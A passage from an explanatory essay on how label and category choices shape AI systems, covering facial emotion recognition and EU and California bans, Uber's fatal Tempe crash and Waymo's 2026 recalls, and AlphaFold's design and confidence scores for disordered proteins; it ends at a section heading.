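The slope of the expected loss is zero when $a/q=(1-a)/(1-q)$, which means $q=a$. A perfectly trained network therefore outputs how often annotators would choose "anger" for such a face. As with the spam filter, a high test score shows only that the network predicts the annotators' labels well.

Finally, an employer uses the network on staff in video calls, or a school uses it on a class. A worker lowers her brows at a spreadsheet, the network outputs 0.83, and her manager's screen shows "Angry: 83%". The output means that about 83 in 100 annotators would call her face angry. The screen presents it as an 83% chance that she is angry, or perhaps as the strength of her anger, although no calculation was done to get from the annotators' opinions to her emotion. This change in meaning began when the data set's makers stored an annotator's opinion in a column named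 "emotion", and the label on the manager's screen completed it.

The original number has legitimate uses. For example, an actor or public speaker may want to know how their expressions come across to strangers, and the annotators' opinion is the right thing to measure for that purpose.

### What faces do when people are angry

Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings to test whether anyone can read an emotional state from facial movements, according to Technology Networks' *Facial expression analysis tells us little about emotion*. The team included psychologists and computer scientists. The studies covered adults in industrial countries and remote communities, infants, and people blind from birth. Two of the reviewers had earlier published work on "recognizing" emotions that used only posed photographs, an approach they now called flawed.

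"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" examines how reliably a facial expression accompanies an emotion (whether angry people scowl), how specific it is to that emotion (whether people scowl only when angry), and whether the answers generalize across cultures and situations. The paper counts a reliability of 70% to 90% as strong evidence and 20% to 39% as weak.

On reliability, they relied mainly on a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. Researchers in these studies typically evoked an emotion, for example with a film clip, and recorded how people's faces moved. The expected face appeared in 22% of the episodes on average, and the averages for individual emotions ran from 11% to 35%. For anger, The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes Barrett's figure that people scowl about 25% of the time. A later essay by Barrett,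 excerpted in *Darwin Was Wrong*, gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls.

Most studies never reported how often people scowl for other reasons, and Barrett and colleagues describe specificity as "largely unknown". *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* lists concentration, confusion, scepticism, pain, physical effort and triumph among the states in which people lower their brows, and Barrett's essay adds having gas.

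Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 produced the smile that is supposed to reveal real happiness, one that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. People from different cultures can also read the same face differently. Maori and Trobriand Islanders reliably read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which basic emotion theory assigns to fear, as a threat.

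People's faces match the expressions the theory predicts much more closely when they pose an emotion on request than when they feel it. Data sets made from web searches probably contain many posed expressions, so a network trained on them learns the faces that people believe go with an emotion such as anger.

### A perfect classifier that is usually wrong

How much these gaps matter depends on how common anger is, as a calculation with illustrative rates can show. Only the first rate has any basis in the studies.

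Suppose that people are angry in 5% of a set of 2,000 short video clips of people at work, and that they scowl in 25% of those clips and in 10% of the others. Suppose also that annotators label every scowl, and nothing else, as "anger", and that the classifier always agrees with them.

| | Scowling, flagged as angry | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not angry | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
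| Total | 215 | 1,785 | 2,000 |

The classifier's accuracy on its labels is 100%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person it flags is angry:

$$P(\text{angry}\mid\text{scowl})=\frac{0.25\times0.05}{0.25\times0.05+0.10\times0.95}\approx0.12$$

About seven in eight of the classifier's anger flags are false, and it misses 75 of the 100 clips of angry people. It is right about people's feelings in 1,735 clips, or 87%, while a program that always answered "not angry" would be right in 95%.

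A scowl is still evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5% to 12%. This fits the review's finding that most of the expected facial expressions appear more often than chance. In a place where people are angry half the time, about 71% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, with no change in its label accuracy. The result also depends heavily on the 10% rate of scowling among people who aren't angry. For half the flags to be correct in the original office, that rate would have to be no more than 1.3% of clips. Researchers have rarely measured this rate, and a vendor who quotes only label accuracy leaves it out, although buyers need it more than any other number.

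### Replies and rival schemes

Defenders of basic emotion theory reply that the theory allows for anger without a scowl. They say each emotion has a typical facial expression with variations around it, and they explain larger departures by social rules about what to show, deliberate suppression and cultural "dialects". This may well save the theory, but it doesn't much help an employer who wants to read employees' emotions from their faces, because people have particularly good reasons to hide their anger at work.

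Another reply is that a film clip in a laboratory may not make anyone very angry, in which case the studies understate the link between anger and scowling. This is a fair objection, and Barrett and colleagues accept much of its basis. They explain that no measurement of the body or brain reliably identifies anger, so every study depends on somebody's judgement, usually the participant's own report. But vendors face the same difficulty, since they have no better way of showing that their products are right.

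The most promising reply is that nobody should judge emotion from a face alone. People also use the situation and tone of voice, and a machine could do the same. The critics agree that context matters. In a 2021 experiment described in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, professional actors portrayed the same emotion with varied facial expressions and used similar expressions for different emotions.

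Suppose the system in the office example also detects raised voices, which occur in half of the angry clips and 5% of the others, whether or not the person scowls. Of the 215 scowling clips, about 12 or 13 angry ones and 9 or 10 others would also have a raised voice, so a person who does both is angry 57% of the time, up from 12% for scowling alone. But requiring both signals means the system now catches only about one in eight angry clips. Extra sensors may also add little, since Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance can go up, go down or stay the same in anger.

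Some researchers replace the list with two continuous scales, one for how pleasant a feeling is and one for arousal, meaning how worked up the person is. AffectNet includes such ratings alongside its eight labels. This scheme assumes that two numbers capture what matters about a feeling. It represents mild and mixed states well, but it places anger and fear close together because both are unpleasant and agitated, even though a teacher would want to respond to them very differently.

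Other researchers have lengthened the list. In one study, students in five countries posed 22 emotions, and some researchers now propose distinct expressions for more than 20, including embarrassment and awe. They accept the original theory's view of what kind of thing an emotion is and assume only that it listed too few. There is much less evidence for the added categories than for the original six. The longer lists also tend to follow English vocabulary, which has no single word for *gigil*, the urge to squeeze something cute.

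*Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) contrasts closed sets of emotions with an open vocabulary, which lets a model answer in any words. Designers using an open vocabulary don't have to fix the number of emotions in advance, but the approach assumes that everyday emotion words refer to states an observer can detect.

The most modest option is to report only muscle movements. A program would output "brows lowered", which assumes only that the coding system divides up facial movement sensibly. Someone can check this answer against the picture. Coding movements accurately is still hard. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs that coded movements in everyday photographs all scored below 83% accuracy, compared with over 90% for such programs under laboratory conditions. The other schemes all usually get their labels from observers, so they still don't distinguish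 looking angry from being angry.

### Tests of multimodal models

Current multimodal models, which take in pictures, sound and text together, can use the context that older face classifiers lacked, but many of their tests still come from the older data. The survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists FERBench, which has 11,072 images from sources that include AffectNet and RAF-DB, another collection of faces sorted by basic emotion. A new model scores well on FERBench by matching the labels that the earlier annotators chose. The survey also lists SpeechEQ, whose 2,265 dialogues come from scripts that GPT-4o wrote and a speech synthesizer read aloud. Because no speaker felt anything in these dialogues, the labels can only describe how the speech sounds or what the script was written to convey.

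*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on clips with missing or degraded signals. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reached an F1 score of 46.61 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds). GPT-5.4 nano reached 26.21. Most of the models were small and cheap, so the results do not show the best that AI can do in late 2026. When the face was degraded, removing the sound too cut Gemini's score from 49.82 to 37.31 and that of one Qwen model from 46.81 to 30.75. These drops support the defenders' point about voice, though the scores measure only agreement with labels.

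*MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) changes the scoring instead. It gives images several emotion labels and compares a model's answers with the whole distribution of labels, as well as with the dominant emotion. The images are not specifically of faces, but the method would also suit faces. If six annotators choose anger and four choose concentration, a data set could keep both numbers.

### The European ban

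*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The lawmakers gave scientific grounds for the ban, which is unusual. *Recital 44* cites the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems. Barrett and colleagues identified the same three shortcomings, in the same order. The recital adds that the systems are intrusive and that employers and schools hold power over the people they would monitor.

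This second reason explains the ban's scope better than the first. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk but doesn't ban it. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains that a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' emotions. Yet a scowl doesn't reveal a customer's feelings any more reliably than an employee's. More accurate systems would weaken the scientific objection, but they would also be more intrusive.

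The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains the Commission's guidelines in detail. The ban extends to job applicants, students seeking admission, and work done at home or online. It covers only inferences from biometric data such as a face or a voice, so software that looks for anger in an employee's emails falls outside it. The exceptions for safety and medical uses are narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing fraud, and an employer cannot present general monitoring for stress or burnout as medical.

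The law also specifies what counts as an emotion. It lists eleven examples, including shame, satisfaction and amusement, and excludes pain and fatigue as physical states. A camera that detects drowsiness in pilots is therefore allowed. A program that detects a smile or a frown is also allowed, as long as nobody uses it to infer a feeling. The Forum points out that these distinctions are hard to draw, since people can mistake expressions of pain or tiredness for signs of emotion. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcriber that infers emotions as a side feature.

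The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for a ban on AI-made sexual images that was added to Article 5 on 2 December 2026.

Enforcement has been slow to start. In early 2026 the opening article of the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported no enforcement action under any of the bans. That September, Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries. The Hungarian data protection authority had already used older privacy law in 2022 to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing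 emotions in recorded voices.

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict workers' emotions, with penalties of up to 500 dollars per violation. Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, notes that the law's definition of these tools includes those that collect communications, so the law may cover the emails that the European ban leaves out.

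## Self-driving cars: object categories and the situations they leave out

In a self-driving car, other software acts on a label within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to check it the way a manager who sees "Angry: 83%" on a screen can ask the employee. In many of these cars, software groups the sensor readings into objects, gives each object a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", predicts where it will go, and then plans the car's own path. Designers have to choose the classes, as they did for ImageNet, but here each class also comes with an assumption about how its members move.

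On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had computed and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

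### From class to predicted path

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The software classed every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The class usually determined the object's predicted goal. For example, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane with the traffic. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal, treated them as standing still, and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's way.

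The prediction also used the object's tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had found it so far. In the simplest case, two positions $x$, measured a time $\Delta$ apart, give a velocity, and the velocity gives a forecast for a time $\tau$ later:

$$v=\frac{x_t-x_{t-\Delta}}{\Delta},\qquad \hat{x}_{t+\tau}=x_t+v\,\tau$$

A system cannot calculate velocity from a single position. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second covers 3.6 metres, about the width of a traffic lane, in 2.6 seconds. A forecast that has this person standing still would be wrong by about one lane after that time.

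Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the new prediction then depended on the goal associated with the new class. In effect, the design assumed that things do not change kind, so when the software reclassified a vehicle as a bicycle, it proceeded as if the vehicle had gone and a bicycle had just appeared. The design made no allowance for the software revising its classification of an object that had stayed the same.

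### The last 5.6 seconds

The table lists the main changes in class and predicted path that the NTSB extracted from the car's data. The distances assume a steady 43.5 mph (19.4 metres per second), close to the car's actual speed for most of this time.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 109 m | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 101 m | other | standing still |
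| 4.2 | 82 m | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 76 m | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 53 m | switches between vehicle and other | standing still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 51 m | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 49 m | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 29 m | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 23 m | bicycle | along the car's own lane |

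The sensors detected Herzberg early and kept tracking her until the crash. From 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would stand still only when it had just reclassified her. When it kept the same class long enough to build up a little history, it used the goal for that class to predict that she would move along the lane beside the car's, although she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

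A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would still have let the car stop in time, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. From the car's speed at that point, a stop within those limits takes about 42 metres, 26 while the braking builds up and 16 at the maximum, and the car had about 51 metres left. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had 23 metres left and needed at least 27, even if the brakes had reached their allowed maximum at once.

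### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software had a "pedestrian" class, but it assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, so it had no default prediction that someone might cross in the middle of a block.

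This explains the software's wrong path prediction better than its wrong classification. According to the NTSB, the software could predict a midblock crossing from a person's measured speed, provided it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. So it might have coped with a jaywalker it recognised as a person, and it is unclear how the missing crosswalk prevented that recognition. One guess is that the bicycle contributed, since someone walking beside a bicycle doesn't fit neatly under either "pedestrian" or "bicyclist".

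After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber found that this version would have classed Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and because the new version included other changes, it does not show how much keeping the earlier positions alone would have helped.

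### The other causes

The NTSB named the safety driver, not the software's classes, as the probable cause of the crash. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was distracted by her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard.

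The contributing factors the NTSB listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers, and its lack of measures against the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. The NTSB blamed all three on Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

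The braking design was a separate problem. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second without alerting the driver, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the car was designed to sound a warning and slow gently instead of braking as hard as the system allowed. Removing the one-second wait alone would have made little difference, since the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber's other braking limits mattered more. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the full force had been available at once.

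Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere and their braking commands might conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system also used a short list of categories, including pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals, so a short list does not by itself make a crash likely.

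The NTSB treated the classification trouble as an expected limitation of a system under development, and one that Uber should have planned for. This seems a fair way to divide the responsibility. The car was on course to hit Herzberg because of its object classes and the history it discarded, and the other failures meant that nothing stopped it. Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times, but that testing had not made up for these problems.

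### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. It issued several recalls in 2026, which usually meant updating software, since Waymo owns the cars.

Waymo's first recall about freeways, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles and followed 13 listed incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo wrote that its software might have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

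Waymo's update was meant to help its cars recognise construction zones, give those zones higher priority, and slow a car down when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every affected car had the update by 29 June.

The problem came back, with at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard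 to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide on 18 November, a date inferred from Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, both apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall has no final fix yet, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents.

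The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

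These accounts do not establish that Waymo's software lacked a category. The June remedy refers to construction zones as something the software could already detect, though not reliably enough. One of the two faults Waymo gave for the June recall is not about recognition, because software can identify a construction zone correctly and still give it too little weight against another hazard. A recall in May was similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

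A closed lane is a different kind of thing from a pedestrian. The cones are objects, but the closure is a rule about the space behind them, which may be empty. A car can avoid every object and still enter the lane by driving between the cones. An officer's signal also changes what a driver may do without changing the road, and it still applies when a truck hides the officer. Rivers describes the fault behind the hand-signal recall as failing to stay stopped. That resembles the Tempe crash, where the software discarded information it still needed, but it is unclear from the public accounts what Waymo's software did with the officer's signal.

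School buses raise a related difficulty, because other traffic must wait when one stops with its red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars had stopped for such a bus and then driven on too early. The filing also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding "priority vehicles". A car should get out of the way of a fire engine but wait for a school bus that is letting children off, so a category that covered both would need different rules for each. In November 2026 NHTSA began looking into whether the recall had worked, and Claims Journal notes that most of the violations happened after Waymo's update.

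### Waymo's safety record

The case for Waymo is that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Its chief safety officer had earlier claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (about 92% fewer) in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

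The company made these comparisons itself, and they depend on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic. But small errors in the comparison would not remove a difference as large as 82%. The record is good evidence that a car can handle most traffic well with imperfect categories. People have their own weaknesses, including alcohol and phones, so adding a human does not always help, as the Tempe safety driver's phone use showed.

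The record is less informative about rare situations. The count of injury crashes leaves out a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything, however dangerous it was for the workers there. The 24 freeway incidents in the two recalls can't be converted to a rate without the number of freeway trips, or compared with human driving without a count of human drivers who make the same mistake. Deaths are also hard to compare so far, because 270 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three at the recent American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

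### Tracking things without naming them

One remedy for the trouble in Tempe is to track whatever takes up space, whether or not the software can say what it is. Robots have done this since the 1980s with occupancy grids, which Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed at Carnegie Mellon University. A grid divides the surroundings into cells and stores, for each cell, the probability $p$ that something fills it. In the standard version, which starts from even odds, each new sensor reading updates the odds:

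$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the reading gives by itself. Three independent readings of 70% multiply the odds by $(7/3)^3\approx 12.7$, which raises the probability that the cell is full from 50% to about 93%. The calculation doesn't use object classes, so the cells that a woman with a bicycle occupies count as full however the software would classify her.

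A basic grid records where things are but does not predict where they will go. In 2022 Tesla presented a network that uses camera images to estimate which cells are full and how fast their contents are moving. A system like this could have predicted Herzberg's path from her sideways movement alone.

An occupancy grid divides space into "full" and "empty", which do not correspond to "dangerous" and "safe". Steam from a manhole can fill cells that a car may safely drive through, while a closed lane can be empty and floodwater can look like a flat road. Object classes also help predict what will happen next. A child standing still on the kerb might run into the road, but a rubbish bin of about the same size won't. It therefore makes sense to use an occupancy grid alongside a list of classes, so that an object without a good label still counts as an obstacle.

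### End-to-end driving

In end-to-end driving, engineers train one network to turn sensor data directly into steering or a path, usually by having it copy human drivers, so they do not have to define a list of objects for one part of the software to pass to the next. In 2016 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia used about 72 hours of driving data to train a network to steer from the images of a single front camera. The network learned to respond to the edges of the road, though nobody had labelled them.

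Nvidia trained its network to minimize the squared difference between the network's steering and the human driver's. If half of all drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the steering angle with the smallest expected squared error is the average, which takes the car straight into the branch. Designers can avoid this by having the network choose among several complete paths, but they then have to decide what a path is and how many seconds it should cover.

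Another weakness of copying people is that good drivers rarely show how to recover from a bad mistake. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale at Waymo reported in 2018 that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for a network to drive well by imitation alone. Their network, ChauffeurNet, took as input a drawing of the road with other road users as boxes, so it was not fully end-to-end. They added examples with the car artificially pushed off course, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Calculating those penalties required the locations of other objects and the edge of the road, so these categories were part of the training objective as well as the input.

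Later designs also keep many of the old categories. EMMA, a research model that Waymo presented in 2024, takes in camera images and writes the car's future path as text. Its developers also trained it to put boxes around objects and to outline the road, and they found that learning the three tasks together improved its results on each. Waymo, whose safety record makes the best case for driverless cars, said in late 2025 that its driving system combines learned internal signals with explicit objects and road features.

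A network that drove without predefined object categories would still learn from data that people had selected. Engineers who want more examples of construction zones or school buses have to search their recordings, which is easier when a situation already has a name. They can also find problems that nobody had thought to list by looking for moments when a human driver took over. Human drivers mostly stay out of closed lanes, so a network might learn to do so without anyone defining a closure. Police officers' gestures are rarer and vary from one officer to the next, so it is harder to collect enough examples of them.

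Removing the categories would also make crashes harder to investigate. The NTSB could trace the errors in Tempe because Uber's software had recorded a class and a predicted path for Herzberg at each step. An end-to-end network produces records like these only if its designers give it extra outputs for them, and investigators would then have to check whether those outputs were related to how the car steered.

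## AlphaFold: a protein as a chain of rigid pieces with one shape

Designers of end-to-end driving systems try to do better by building fewer categories into a network, but AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded with many assumptions built in. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, designed it to treat a protein as a set of rigid pieces that settle into one shape. For most of the proteins tested, its predictions are about as accurate as experiments. They are much less reliable for proteins that have no fixed shape or have several shapes.

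### What a protein structure is

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, which a cell joins in the order a gene specifies. Each of the 20 standard kinds of amino acid adds the same few atoms to the chain's backbone, plus a side chain of its own, which can be as small as one hydrogen atom (glycine) or as bulky as a ring of six carbons (phenylalanine). Biologists call an amino acid in a chain a residue. Most chains fold in the cell, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein can do, for instance whether it has a pocket that a particular drug fits. A protein structure is a list of the 3D positions of the atoms.

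Measuring a protein's structure takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had measured structures, out of billions with known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had covered 17% of the residues in human proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit the structures they measure. The archive over-represents proteins that keep a steady shape, because many of its structures come from crystals, which form only when vast numbers of copies of a protein pack together in much the same shape.

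The idea that each sequence has one shape is older than AlphaFold. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, removed the chemicals, and found that the enzyme refolded by itself and worked again. He concluded that the sequence determines the shape, at least under normal conditions.

### The design of AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 represents the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle of three atoms, with a position and an orientation. If an atom sits at $x_{\text{local}}$ in the coordinates of triangle $i$, its place in the whole protein is

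$$x = R_i\,x_{\text{local}} + t_i$$

where $R_i$ is a rotation and $t_i$ a shift. Bond lengths and angles inside the triangle hardly vary in nature, so the network doesn't have to predict them, and a few more angles fix the side chain.

The chain is the least firmly built-in part. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. The network then moves each one separately, which often breaks the chain but lets the network correct one stretch without moving the rest. A penalty late in training encourages proper joins, and a conventional physics program repairs any that are still wrong in the final prediction, which makes the structure tidier but no more accurate.

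The second assumption is that a protein has no top or bottom. AlphaFold 2's main training objective compares prediction and experiment from the position of each residue in turn. Relative to residue $k$, atom $i$ is at $R_k^{-1}(x_i-t_k)$. Suppose someone turns the whole protein by a rotation $Q$ and moves it by $s$. Then $R_k$ becomes $QR_k$, and both $x_i$ and $t_k$ turn and move too, so the new relative position is

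$$(QR_k)^{-1}\big(Qx_i+s-Qt_k-s\big)=R_k^{-1}(x_i-t_k)$$

which is the same as before. The network's internal calculations have the same kind of symmetry, so it needs no examples to learn that an upside-down protein is still the same protein.

No rotation turns a protein into its mirror image, just as no rotation turns a left glove into a right one. If an atom sits above the plane through three others, its reflection sits below that plane, although all the distances between atoms stay the same. AlphaFold's objective distinguishes the two structures, which an objective based only on distances could not do. Jumper and colleagues call it the main source of correct handedness, or chirality, in AlphaFold's predictions.

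AlphaFold 2 also uses evidence from evolution. It first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two residues touch, a mutation that makes one bigger may survive only if another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. Positions that change together across many relatives are therefore probably close together in the folded protein. The method assumes that the relatives share a shape. Accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little beyond 100.

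The assumption of a single shape affects how the network combines this evidence. The network keeps a table of information about every pair of residues and updates it three residues at a time. In a single shape, if residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. But a protein with two shapes might have A touching B in one and B touching C in the other, with A and C always far apart. The two contacts are real, but no single structure can contain them. In any case, AlphaFold 2 outputs one set of coordinates.

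### The 2020 contest

Every two years, a contest called CASP gives teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, and the teams predict the structures. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms over 3,144 whole chains that had no close match in the training data.

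Since then, predictions for single proteins have had little room to improve. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no gain in the 2024 contest and think that most predictions already match experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predictions.

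It is less clear how much the rigid pieces contributed. Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in geometry with helping the network learn efficiently from a limited archive. But *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing most of the complexity from the part of AlphaFold 2 that moves the pieces had only a modest effect on accuracy. AlphaFold 3 kept the processing of residue pairs largely unchanged, so that processing was probably more important.

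### What the confidence score measures

AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It is a prediction of another score, lDDT, which someone could calculate if they had the measured structure. For one residue, they would take the measured distances to everything within 15 ångströms and find the share $s_c$ that the prediction reproduces to within $c$ ångströms, for four values of $c$:

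$$\text{lDDT}=\frac{100}{4}\,(s_{0.5}+s_1+s_2+s_4)$$

If a residue has 20 such distances, and 12, 16, 18 and 20 of them pass the four tests respectively, its score is 82.5. Users generally take a predicted score above 70 to mean that the backbone is right, and a score above 90 to mean that the details are right too.

On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the average predicted score correlated well with the true one (0.76). AlphaFold is in a much better position than the software behind "Angry: 83%" because its score estimates agreement with physical measurements, and anyone who measures the protein can check it.

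But the score estimates how well the prediction agrees with a structure of the kind found in the archive. A score of 95 doesn't mean that the protein spends 95% of its time in that shape, and it doesn't show whether the protein has other shapes. The score is also local, so two halves of a protein can each score well while their arrangement is wrong. AlphaFold therefore supplies a separate estimate of the error in the relative positions of distant parts.

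### Proteins with no fixed shape

About 30 to 40% of human proteins are intrinsically disordered, according to *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025). These proteins work without settling into a stable shape, or have long stretches that don't settle into one. AlphaFold 2 cannot output "no fixed shape", and it usually draws such a stretch as a long loose ribbon.

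The confidence score partly makes up for this, because it tends to be low in these stretches. Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022), in *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*, tested AlphaFold's output as a detector of disorder and found it highly competitive. Reading a low score as "possibly disordered" therefore gives a user useful information that the coordinates alone would hide. *The Disordome Paradigm* (October 2026) argues that the mismatch is still fundamental, because a disordered protein works by moving among many shapes and a single ribbon isn't a typical one.

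The more serious errors occur in predictions with high confidence scores. *DisProt in 2024*, which describes a database of experimentally confirmed disorder, lists proteins that are disordered on their own but have confident AlphaFold predictions. Calsequestrin-1 folds when it binds calcium, and 4E-BP2 folds after the cell attaches phosphate groups to it. These predictions probably show a real shape, but one that the protein has only under particular conditions. Others may show no real shape. *Fold or flop* (2026) examined 273 proteins with confirmed disorder and no measured structure. In some groups of predictions, AlphaFold 2 assigned regular structure, mostly long helices, to as many as 80% of the disordered residues.

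### Partners and second shapes

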